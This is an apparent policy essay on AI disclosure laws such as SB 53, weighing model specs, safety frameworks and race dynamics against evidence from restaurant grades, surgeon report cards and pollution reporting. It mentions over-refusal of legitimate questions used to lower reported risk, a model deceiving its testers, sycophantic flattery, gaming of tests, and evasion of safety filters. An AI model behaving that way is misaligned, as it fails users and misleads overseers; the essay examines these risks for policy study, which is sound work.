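The inequality assumes that people can agree on what counts as a breach. In 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the results of its safety tests. According to Transformer, some people argued that this was consistent with the promise, because the text did not say that the report had to come out with the model. If they were right, *p* was close to zero for a late report, since Google could have published it at almost any time without clearly breaking its word.

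Anyone can check whether a developer kept a promise to publish the report on the day of release. Other promises are just as precise but concern events inside the company. If a developer promises that testers will spend 200 hours trying to break a model's safeguards before release, customers cannot tell whether the testers stopped after 40 hours.

A developer can also escape a precise promise by changing it, as developers have done with their safety frameworks. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer discloses and justifies the change. Let *A* be the business the developer would lose by announcing a weaker framework. The developer keeps its original promise only if *B* is smaller than both *p*(*F* + *L*) and *A*. Suppose the delay would cost $154 million, *p* is 0.3, and a discovered breach would cost the developer $800 million in lost business. The expected cost of breaking the promise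 is about $240 million, so the developer will not break it. But if announcing a weaker framework would cost only $50 million in lost business, the developer will rewrite the promise and release the model.

The duty to publish changes increases *A*, because customers cannot object to a change they have not heard about. A waiting period would do more. If a weaker framework took effect only 90 days after its announcement, a developer could not use it to avoid a four-week delay.

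Some freedom to revise is useful, though. A framework written two years ago may require a test that researchers have since shown to be worthless, and continuing to run it makes nobody safer. Requiring developers to explain each change helps readers tell this kind of revision from a weakened commitment, provided the explanation is specific enough for an expert to dispute.

### Evidence that the developer keeps its word

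In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (2026), a post for the AI governance research organization GovAI, Chan applies similar reasoning to model specs. A published spec could help parents decide whether to let their children use a chatbot and give the public something to comment on. Chan argues that these benefits are likely only if people have evidence about whether the model follows its spec. Without it, parents may trust a model that ignores the rules about children, or avoid one that follows them. A developer could also respond to public complaints by editing the spec without changing the model.

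Some of the evidence comes from observing models through tests, users' experiences and incident reports, but it has gaps. A user may not realize that a model has manipulated her, and tests that use short conversations can miss safeguards that weaken over very long ones. It can also be unclear whether anyone has tested a given rule. Chan gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model. The card discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but does not clearly evaluate whether it stays within the limits a user has agreed to, for instance by pausing to ask for approval.

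Other evidence concerns what the developer does to make its model comply. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began making antisemitic comments after someone changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) without authorization. Chan points out that the risk framework xAI issued the following month described no measures to prevent such changes. Readers could not tell from the framework whether the company had fixed the problem.

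Chan proposes that developers report a test result for every behavior in the spec or explain why they have none, publish further results after release, and keep a public record of serious violations. Chan also proposes that they describe who is responsible for compliance and how they check it. For system prompts, a developer could eventually use hardware-signed attestation, in which chips produce a cryptographic proof that the prompt in use matches the published one. Outsiders would not have to trust the developer's claim, although the technique might slow the model down.

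Most of the other proposals still depend on trust. A developer could exaggerate its compliance or make honest mistakes in measuring it. Even accurate figures can be hard to interpret. If a rule applies in a million conversations a day, a model that follows it 98% of the time breaks it 20,000 times a day. That might be tolerable for a rule about expressing uncertainty, but it would be appalling for OpenAI's rule against sexual content involving minors. A low score might also reflect a difficult rule rather than a careless developer.

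Chan recommends these steps to developers but leaves open whether governments should require them. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must already send their specs to the AI Office, and Chan thinks they may also have to document compliance with the specs' rules that bear on systemic risks, such as rules against manipulation. They probably don't have to document compliance with the rest of the spec.

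### Complaining instead of leaving

All these penalties depend largely on people taking their money or labor elsewhere, for example by canceling a subscription. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in a 1970 book about how people respond when companies and other organizations decline. He contrasted it with "voice", which means trying to change the organization by complaining, arguing or organizing. A customer who publishes a critique of a safety test is using voice.

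Voice suits catastrophic risk better in some ways, because people who have never bought anything from a developer can still criticize it. Critics also tell the company what is wrong, while it may not know why a customer cancelled a subscription.

Hirschman saw that leaving and complaining can strengthen or weaken each other. A company listens more carefully to a complaint from someone who might leave. But the people who care most about quality, who would have been the most effective critics, often leave first. If the safety researchers at an AI company resign over a weak framework, the company loses valuable staff, and the colleagues who remain may be less willing or able to object to the next weak framework.

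The encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, named after Hirschman's book, notes that he gave no general model of how people choose between exit and voice. It adds that he treated organizations that fail to respond to decline as pathologies and did not build them into his theory. That gap matters for AI disclosure because the developer decides whether to respond, and it may find that it loses little by ignoring critics.

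### Four proposals for giving the public a voice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047. In October 2024, shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, they set out what they could agree on in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024). They argued that the public cannot deliberate about AI policy if even many experts do not know what companies are building, and that this ignorance could lead legislators to pass a harmful law or to do nothing when they should act. Each of the four measures they proposed could be a legal requirement or a voluntary commitment.

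1. Developers would tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, as defined in their own safety plans. They would not have to reveal how they achieved it, and a federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
2. They would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, for example in a model spec.
3. They would publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will follow those principles or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They could redact sensitive parts, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
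4. Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks would have legal protection, based on the final text of SB 1047.

The second measure, publishing the spec, can make criticism more precise. If a chatbot flatters a user who describes a foolish business plan, outsiders may not know whether the developer intended this. A published spec lets them check. If the flattery violates the spec, they can report it as a fault, and researchers can collect such reports to study how training goes wrong. If the spec allows it, they can criticize the policy. Kokotajlo and Ball also thought people had a democratic right to know what principles guide systems that may become part of their economy and government.

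SB 53 protects employees too, but it does not require specs or full safety cases, and reports on unreleased models stay confidential. The public may therefore learn about a dangerous capability months after the developer does.

### What critics need

Criticism can work even if very few people read the documents. Suppose a safety test has a serious flaw, and each expert who reads the report on it has a 5% chance of spotting the flaw. If five experts read the report independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is 23%. With 50 experts, it is 92%. But if the developer has left out the page that would reveal the flaw, none of them can find it.

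Published test results may lack the detail that even a determined reader needs to judge a model's risk. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's published biological risk tests for its model o1-preview. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A critic in that position can usefully point out that the evidence is inadequate, but cannot say whether the model is dangerous.

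Critics often need to examine the model as well as the report. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that outside scrutinizers need access to versions of the model without its safeguards, permission to retrain it for testing, and information about how the developer built it. They also need time, money and computing power. The paper recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before a developer releases a frontier model. Some developers now make several releases in that time.

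No single team has all the necessary expertise. An expert on language models may be unable to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work, and some knowledge about biological weapons exists only within governments. Anderljung and colleagues also want scrutinizers to look for problems that nobody has listed in advance. Results from a fixed set of tests are easy to compare across companies, but a company can prepare for the tests, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests.

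A developer that decides who gets access can quietly exclude its harshest critics, pay for friendly treatment, put awkward questions off limits, or stop an evaluator from publishing. The paper therefore recommends that developers give up some control over each of these decisions. It also calls for legal protection for people who test models in good faith, covering both retaliation and lawsuits, because researchers who fear punishment for an honest mistake will stick to safe, routine checks. SB 53 gives outside researchers no such protection.

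The developer must also have a reason to respond, and it has an obvious one if a critic has found an honest mistake that makes the product worse. In 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and Transformer suggested that outside experts might have spotted the problem. That is speculative, but OpenAI would presumably have welcomed the warning. A developer will be less receptive to a critic who says that a profitable model should not be on the market, and may act only if it expects to lose customers, staff or political support because of the criticism.

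Critics also disagree about which document would help them most. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues that developers should publish the evidence on both sides rather than an argument that a model is safe. Such a risk report would cover whether the company had kept its commitments, what had gone wrong, what relevant employees thought about the danger, and where the evidence was too thin to rule a risk out. The paper warns that researchers who have to write a safety case may start thinking like advocates, especially if the company is likely to proceed however weak the case is. It also argues that checking compliance with existing safety policies would not be enough, because those policies are too weak and vague.

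The post considers the objection that a company may hide unfavorable evidence or never look for it. If people expect a safety case and the company cannot produce a good one, they can conclude that it should stop. If they expect only a collection of evidence, the company can say that nobody has found a compelling sign of danger. The author accepts that the burden of proof should fall on developers but predicts that they would simply write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not lead to strong action. Redwood Research therefore suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report, alongside criticism of it.

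### How disclosure can backfire

Stronger enforcement can lead developers to promise less. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could make them write vaguer specs or leave out the behaviors they find hardest to achieve. The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks, as the earlier example shows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a precise promise will one day require the four-week delay that would cost it $154 million, and that a discovered breach would cost it $501 million in fines and lost business.

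If *p* is only 0.03, breaking the promise has an expected cost of about $15 million, so the developer would break it if the situation arose. The situation has a 20% chance of arising, so the expected cost at the time of making the promise is $3 million. If *p* is 0.5, a breach has an expected cost of about $250 million, so the developer would keep the promise and accept the delay. The expected cost of making the promise is then $31 million. The precise promise is now credible, but the developer will make it only if it expects at least $31 million in return, for example from customers who want a reliable supplier. Otherwise it will write only that it takes "appropriate measures".

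SB 53 does not fully prevent this, because it lets developers decide how demanding their frameworks are. A legislature could require numerical thresholds or named tests, but the law would then fix details that may soon be out of date. Customers and critics could also treat vagueness as a bad sign, as buyers treat silence in the theory of unraveling. Chan adds that a developer might still pursue a difficult behavior in private and announce it after succeeding, so a less ambitious spec does not necessarily mean a worse model.

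Openness can also attract blame. Suppose two companies each discover that a model has deceived its testers. One describes the incident in a 200-page system card, while the other publishes two pages and leaves it out. Journalists can write only about the first company, and its executives may decide to publish a shorter card next year. A mandate for all developers reduces this disadvantage because the second company has to report too, but a company that runs more tests will still have more bad results to publish. Critics can help by asking, whenever they attack one company's disclosure, whether its competitors have disclosed the same thing.

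Publishing some details would help people misuse a model. Chan's example is a list of the signals that a developer monitors, which attackers could use to get around its safety filters. Information about training methods could help competitors or hostile states build similar models. Developers therefore need to redact some text, but they can also redact findings that are merely embarrassing. Redwood Research proposes that each company publish a redaction policy and let independent experts see the full report. The experts would tell the public whether the company had followed its policy and whether the redacted text contained important evidence of risk.

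### Does information make companies race?

Another worry is what competitors learn about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

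A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. The paper solves for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

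Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one leads by 0.2, and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1. It would then have almost a 10% chance of avoiding disaster, which it prefers to losing. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.2, so that its rival could overtake it only by taking no precautions. The leader wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could have chosen a safety level of 0.8 and reduced the risk to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

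The result is different when teams know less. If they know nobody's capabilities, including their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), again up to 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). The paper's formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
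|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they cannot tell when the race is close. Once teams know their own capability, learning about rivals raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first row, makes almost no difference with five teams, and lowers the risk from 78% to 67% in the last row. In the last row, enmity is low and skill matters little, so weak teams that know only their own capability cut corners even when they are comfortably ahead.

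The first column is not a realistic option for AI companies, which sell their models and can test their competitors' models. Armstrong and colleagues thought that anyone's ability to control what teams know would probably be limited. Their model also covers only information about capability. Its teams cannot make binding promises or check each other's precautions, and no customer, critic or government can penalize them for recklessness. The model therefore gives some reason for caution about Kokotajlo and Ball's first measure, which would require announcing capabilities, but no reason to conceal whether a developer has kept its safety promises. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams would need to agree to slow down together.

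Kokotajlo once opposed openness for similar reasons, fearing that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. In 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he meant a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He now thought rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that the Chinese government would learn about an American project through spying even if the American public did not. He cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since its leaders kept it secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

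On this view, secrecy mostly excludes the people who could help. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them, and he expected the gap to grow. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful system in the world was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide how to respond to their warnings.

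Kokotajlo's remedy combines a promise with the means to expose a breach. Chief executives would publicly promise not to train AGI in secret. Companies would also commit to reporting rules, or governments would impose them, that made it impossible to train AGI in secret without breaking the rules. For instance, once a company's models reached a certain score, it would publish the capabilities of its best internal systems. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, and keep a public safety case up to date. Kokotajlo thought this could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for errors. The public would not receive the model weights, so terrorists could not simply download the system.

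The comparison with the Soviet Union works less well for competition between American companies, which probably cannot spy on each other as effectively as a government can. Reports about unreleased models could show a leading developer's rivals which research directions are working and help them persuade investors to fund their efforts to catch up. If a developer with a comfortable lead would have used that lead to work on safety, a closer race could be worse. Kokotajlo concedes that disclosure has drawbacks and says he is not confident in his argument, but he does not estimate how much faster rivals would move. The harm would be small if industry insiders already know most of what the reports would contain and only the public does not.

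Kokotajlo also hoped that publicity would make it harder for a small group to use AGI to seize power. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts this. The commenter argues that power would belong to whoever chose the system's goals, and that publicity would probably move that choice from the company to the President. The commenter adds that even a sincere attempt to consult everyone might fail, because no existing process reliably combines the preferences of so many people. This is a serious objection to Kokotajlo's argument about power, but it does not undermine his argument about error, because an outside researcher can find a flaw in a safety case no matter who controls the company. Kokotajlo admits, though, that the same small group would still decide whether to act on it.

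## Field studies of older disclosure rules

Theory doesn't settle how strongly people respond to disclosure. Disclosure laws have applied to other industries for decades, and economists have compared companies before and after those laws took effect, or compared them with similar companies elsewhere. The hard part is always estimating what would have happened without the law.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

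In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years without showing customers the results. Now they issued each restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. A restaurant that scored below 70 got a card showing its numerical score.

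In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, along with tax records of each restaurant's revenue. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Once a restaurant had to display its card, revenue rose by 5.7% if it had an A and by about 0.7% if it had a B, and fell by about 1% if it had a C. For the average restaurant, with revenue of $260,000 a year, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. These estimates are fairly convincing, because inspectors visited at random times and restaurants still waiting for their first card provided a comparison group.

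Hygiene scores also rose, by 4.4 points or about 5%, where display was mandatory. The evidence for this is weaker because every restaurant inspected after the rule took effect received a card, so Jin and Leslie had to rely mainly on comparing scores over time. The county also changed its scoring criteria two months after introducing the cards. They adjusted for that change, but the effects of two changes so close together are hard to separate.

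Each city in the county could decide whether to adopt the rule. In cities that had not yet adopted it, inspectors still issued cards, but owners did not have to display them. Scores in those cities rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as under the mandate. The rise looks like unraveling, but Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have been preparing for the rule, which most cities adopted within a year.

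The revenue figures don't fit the theory of unraveling well. In the voluntary cities, restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers had heard about the mandate but not the exceptions, so they assumed a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. If so, those customers resembled the naive buyers in the theory, and only a mandate could correct their mistake.

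The cards also changed how inspectors behaved. Scores had formed a smooth curve before 1998, but afterwards many restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, cites the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who found inflated grades in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

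How a government presents a score also matters. San Francisco worked with the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A pop-up warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%, although it was based on the same inspections. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

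### Did fewer people fall ill?

Higher scores might only reflect more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie examined hospital records. Admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model that also included other digestive illnesses as a comparison, they estimated that mandatory cards reduced these admissions by 20%.

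That figure was influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had since adopted restaurant grades, and found that officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the debates they identified. The result was also the main evidence for Fung, Graham and Weil's claim that restaurant grades are a model of how to design disclosure.

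Ho and colleagues began to doubt the figure while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They had meant to measure hospital admissions, but these fluctuated so much that the trial would probably have missed even a 20% fall. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the reports of infectious disease that California's doctors and laboratories must file.

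The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which struck Southern California in the mid-1990s. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appears to have been the main cause. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter procedures, and cases fell for years. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995 and so included much of the fall but not the rise before it. Northern California had no such outbreak, which made the rest of the state a poor comparison for Los Angeles.

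Neighboring Orange County was a better comparison because it had the same outbreak but did not grade restaurants. Its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then reran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model produced an effect about as large as the one for Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

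Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the model. It assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California over the original five years, the estimated effect was zero. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 18%, so the grades may still have prevented some illness.

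In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline is statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but point out that it remains pronounced compared with the center and north of the state. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in nearby counties as well, which could have happened if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But the outbreak is the better explanation, because salmonella had started to fall in both Los Angeles and Orange County by 1996, well before the grade cards appeared, and Ho and colleagues tested for regional spillovers and found no significant ones.

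Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for revenue and scores, so the Los Angeles study still supports the claim that customers switch when a grade is easy to see. It also gives some support to the claim that restaurants respond, but it does not establish that meals became safer.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rates of patients who had bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The first reports covered hospitals, and from 1992 the state named individual surgeons too. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. The two states adjusted the rates for patients' health so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not automatically look worse.

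The state can adjust only for what it can observe. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 2% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. His overall death rate is 3.6%. If he turns away half of the very sick patients, it falls to 2.9%, although he has become no better at surgery. If 15% of those he turned away die without the operation, expected deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.1. An adjustment that identified all of the very sick patients would remove his advantage, but he learns things from examining patients that are never recorded in the state's database.

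Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behavior in 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the American public insurance program for the elderly. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, following everyone who came to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon then operated. Surgeons can select patients for bypass surgery, which is usually planned in advance, but a heart attack is an emergency and the patient generally goes to the nearest available hospital.

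After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than expected from the trend elsewhere. Their hospital spending in the year before surgery, which Dranove and colleagues used as a measure of illness, was 4% to 5% lower. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such decline. Surgeons also performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year.

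The sicker patients did worse. They were less likely to receive angioplasty, an alternative procedure that opens the artery with a balloon. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other. Healthier patients gained slightly. Hospital costs rose by 3% to 4%, although this increase was not significant when the comparison was limited to three neighboring states.

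Doctors' accounts support this interpretation. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for very ill patients.

Earlier studies had concluded that New York's reports saved lives. Dranove and colleagues roughly reproduced that result when they looked only at patients who had surgery, whose death rate within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The policy would have looked like a success to anyone who judged it by the published measure.

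The reports did help in one respect, as very ill heart attack patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped to treat them. Patients or the doctors who referred them seem to have used the information. Dranove and colleagues stress that they observed at most four years of the program. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might have stopped operating or improved.

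In other public services, the evidence that users switch is modest. Ho and colleagues mention two studies. In one, ratings of American nursing homes led patients to choose better homes, but only to a "minimal" extent. In the other, school grades moved local house prices in the short term but had less effect as the grades fluctuated from year to year.

### Pressure from people who cannot switch

Pollution is a closer parallel to catastrophic risk from AI than the risks that restaurant diners and heart patients try to avoid, because a chemical plant can harm neighbors who never buy anything from it. Since the late 1980s, American plants have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

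In *Pollution as News* (1995), the political economist James Hamilton studied the inventory's first publication, in June 1989. On the day the figures came out, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value relative to what the movement of the whole market would have predicted. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

Shareholders are not usually exposed to pollution from the plants they own, so they presumably reacted because they expected the figures to cost the companies money through lawsuits, clean-up, new regulation or bad publicity. The result is therefore better evidence that disclosure works through outside pressure than that it works through customers switching. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their reported emissions more than their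 competitors did.

It is less certain that the plants cut their actual emissions by as much, because they produce the figures themselves and may estimate releases rather than measure them. De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared some of the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always correspond to similar reductions in the air. It also compared first digits. In many sets of real measurements, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common. The monitors' readings followed this pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not. This does not prove that anyone lied, since careless estimates could have the same effect.

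The inventory also has reporting thresholds. A plant that uses less than the threshold amount of a chemical does not have to report it, so a small cut in use can remove the plant's entire release of that chemical from the inventory. A plant can also avoid reporting by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which may or may not be safer.

Drinking water provides a cleaner test of how disclosure works when customers can't switch suppliers. Amendments to federal law in 1996 required American water utilities to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use less prominent methods, such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead used this difference in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), which covers 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from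 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the policy reduced total violations at the larger utilities by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

A household can buy bottled water but can hardly change its water company, so lost sales are an unlikely reason for the improvement. Managers may have feared complaints to local officials, or fixed problems in advance to avoid describing them in a letter to every customer. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either one is encouraging for AI disclosure, because neither requires most recipients to read the report.

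However, a utility can avoid a violation without making its water cleaner. *Sampling Out* (2009), by Bennear and Olmstead with Katrina Jessoe, describes one way to do this. Under the rule for coliform bacteria at the time, a large utility was in violation if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A utility with three positives out of 40 samples, or 7.5%, could take 20 more samples. If all of those were clean, its rate would fall to 5% and it would no longer be in violation. The researchers found signs that Massachusetts utilities had done this.

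### Shoppers and recipes

Food labels make it possible to compare how customers and companies respond to the same kind of information. New York City required chain restaurants to post calorie counts in 2008. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) compared transactions at Starbucks shops there with those in Boston and Philadelphia. Calories per transaction fell by 6%, or about 15 calories, almost entirely because customers bought different food or less of it, while their drink purchases hardly changed.

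Even that small response may not be typical. *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (Elbel, Kersh and colleagues, 2009) compared receipts from fast-food customers in low-income parts of New York with receipts from Newark, which had no calorie rule. About 28% of the New Yorkers who noticed the labels said the information had influenced their choice, but the receipts showed no detectable change in the calories they bought.

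Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues combined 60 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019). Labels reduced consumers' calorie intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%. Manufacturers cut sodium by 8.9% and artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by 64.3%.

The change in trans fat is by far the largest of these effects, and it reached shoppers who never look at labels. It fits the idea that companies act in anticipation. But labels probably don't explain all of it. Trans fat was getting a lot of bad publicity at the time, and some governments were banning it. Manufacturers could also replace it with other fats without giving up the product. The meta-analysis found no significant change in the calories or saturated fat in manufacturers' food, although few studies had examined these.

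American labeling rules also let a manufacturer declare zero trans fat if a serving contains less than half a gram, so it can sometimes qualify by declaring a smaller serving.

### What carries over to AI

Unlike most of these rules, SB 53's transparency reports do not give people a number or a grade that means the same thing for every company.

| Disclosure | What people can compare | Who produces the figures |
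|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Hygiene score out of 100 | County inspectors |
| Surgeons' report cards | Deaths after bypass surgery, adjusted for patients' health | State agencies, using hospital records |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Amount of each listed chemical released | The plants |
| Water reports | Contaminant levels and violations of legal limits | The utilities, under federal testing rules |
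| Food labels | Calories and nutrients per serving | The manufacturers |
| SB 53 transparency reports | No common measure of risk | The developers, using tests they choose |

The most encouraging results also came from industries where the government did more than require disclosure. Los Angeles could close a restaurant after two consecutive scores below 60, and water utilities had to meet legal limits on contaminants. People could learn from the reports which restaurants and utilities had broken existing rules. A report under SB 53 can show at most whether a developer has met its own standards. The reduction achieved by water reports is therefore not a good reason to expect AI disclosure to reduce dangerous behavior by a similar 40%.

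The toxic-release data are the nearest equivalent, since companies report their own figures and most of the harm falls on outsiders. Even there, researchers could compare the reports with air monitors that the companies did not control. Independent tests of a released model could similarly check a developer's claims about its ordinary behavior. But outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally unless the developer gives them access.

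AI developers could use each of the gaming methods found in these studies. A company that reports how often its model gives dangerous answers could train the model to refuse anything that sounds risky, including a toxicologist's legitimate questions. The reported rate would fall, but the toxicologist would be turned away, like the heart patient whom no surgeon will accept. A company could also dilute a bad result by adding easy questions to a test, as the water utilities did with clean samples. And if a model scores just above the level at which the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards, the staff grading its answers have more reason to be lenient than the Los Angeles inspectors did, because their employer may face an expensive delay.

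Better measures would limit this. A law could require developers to report both dangerous answers and refusals of legitimate questions, or let an independent body choose the test questions and keep them secret. The surgeons' case suggests tracking everyone a policy might affect, as Dranove and colleagues did with heart attack patients, not only the cases in the published figure.

No improvement in reporting can fully show whether a law reduces catastrophic risk, because there are too few catastrophes to count. Los Angeles County, with about 20,000 restaurants, had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for food-related illness, and economists still could not agree on whether restaurant grades had reduced them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a transparency law halves it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise from 82% to 90%, so ten such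 years would be almost as likely under a useless law as under one that halved the risk.

Comparison groups for SB 53 are also scarce. Researchers could compare Los Angeles restaurants that received their first cards at different times, and Massachusetts utilities above and below a size threshold. SB 53's heavier duties apply to only about five to eight companies, which all became subject to them on the same day and sell much the same models everywhere. A researcher could compare these companies with smaller developers, but those differ in too many other ways. If an incident frightened the whole industry, its effect would also be hard to separate from the law's, as the salmonella outbreak's effect was from that of restaurant grades.

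Researchers can still study things that happen more often, such as how frequently a chatbot breaks one of its published rules, or how long outside testers take to get past a model's safeguards. These measures may be close to what people care about when the harm is to individual users. They are only indirect signs of catastrophic risk, and nobody has observed enough catastrophes to know how well they predict one.

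The older rules also gave companies chances to fail and recover. A Los Angeles restaurant with a C grade could clean its kitchen and pay $161 for a new inspection, and most customers who had eaten there had come to no harm. Graham recommends that AI regulators monitor whether disclosure is working and update the rules often, because past laws needed years of such revision. That approach suits errors in hospital notes or bad advice from chatbots, where regulators will see many failures and can learn from them. But a catastrophe the rules were supposed to prevent might be the first clear evidence that they were inadequate.

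## Experiments and surveys on how people read disclosures

Jin and Leslie could only guess why diners in some parts of Los Angeles County did not hold a missing grade card against a restaurant. In an experiment, researchers can control what each participant knows and observe how they use it. But the participants are often students making small decisions for small sums, so experiments are better for learning how people reason about a disclosure than for predicting what a hospital or a bank will buy.

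### Too much trust in silence

In theory, buyers take a seller's silence as the worst possible news, so nearly all sellers disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information decided whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on what the sender revealed or on the sender's silence. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so they disclosed less than the theory predicts.

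The researchers also asked both sides what they believed. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. They withheld bad news because doing so worked to their advantage. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many assumed the hidden information was better than it was. In the earlier example of the five companies, they would have been among the buyers who overpay for a silent company's product.

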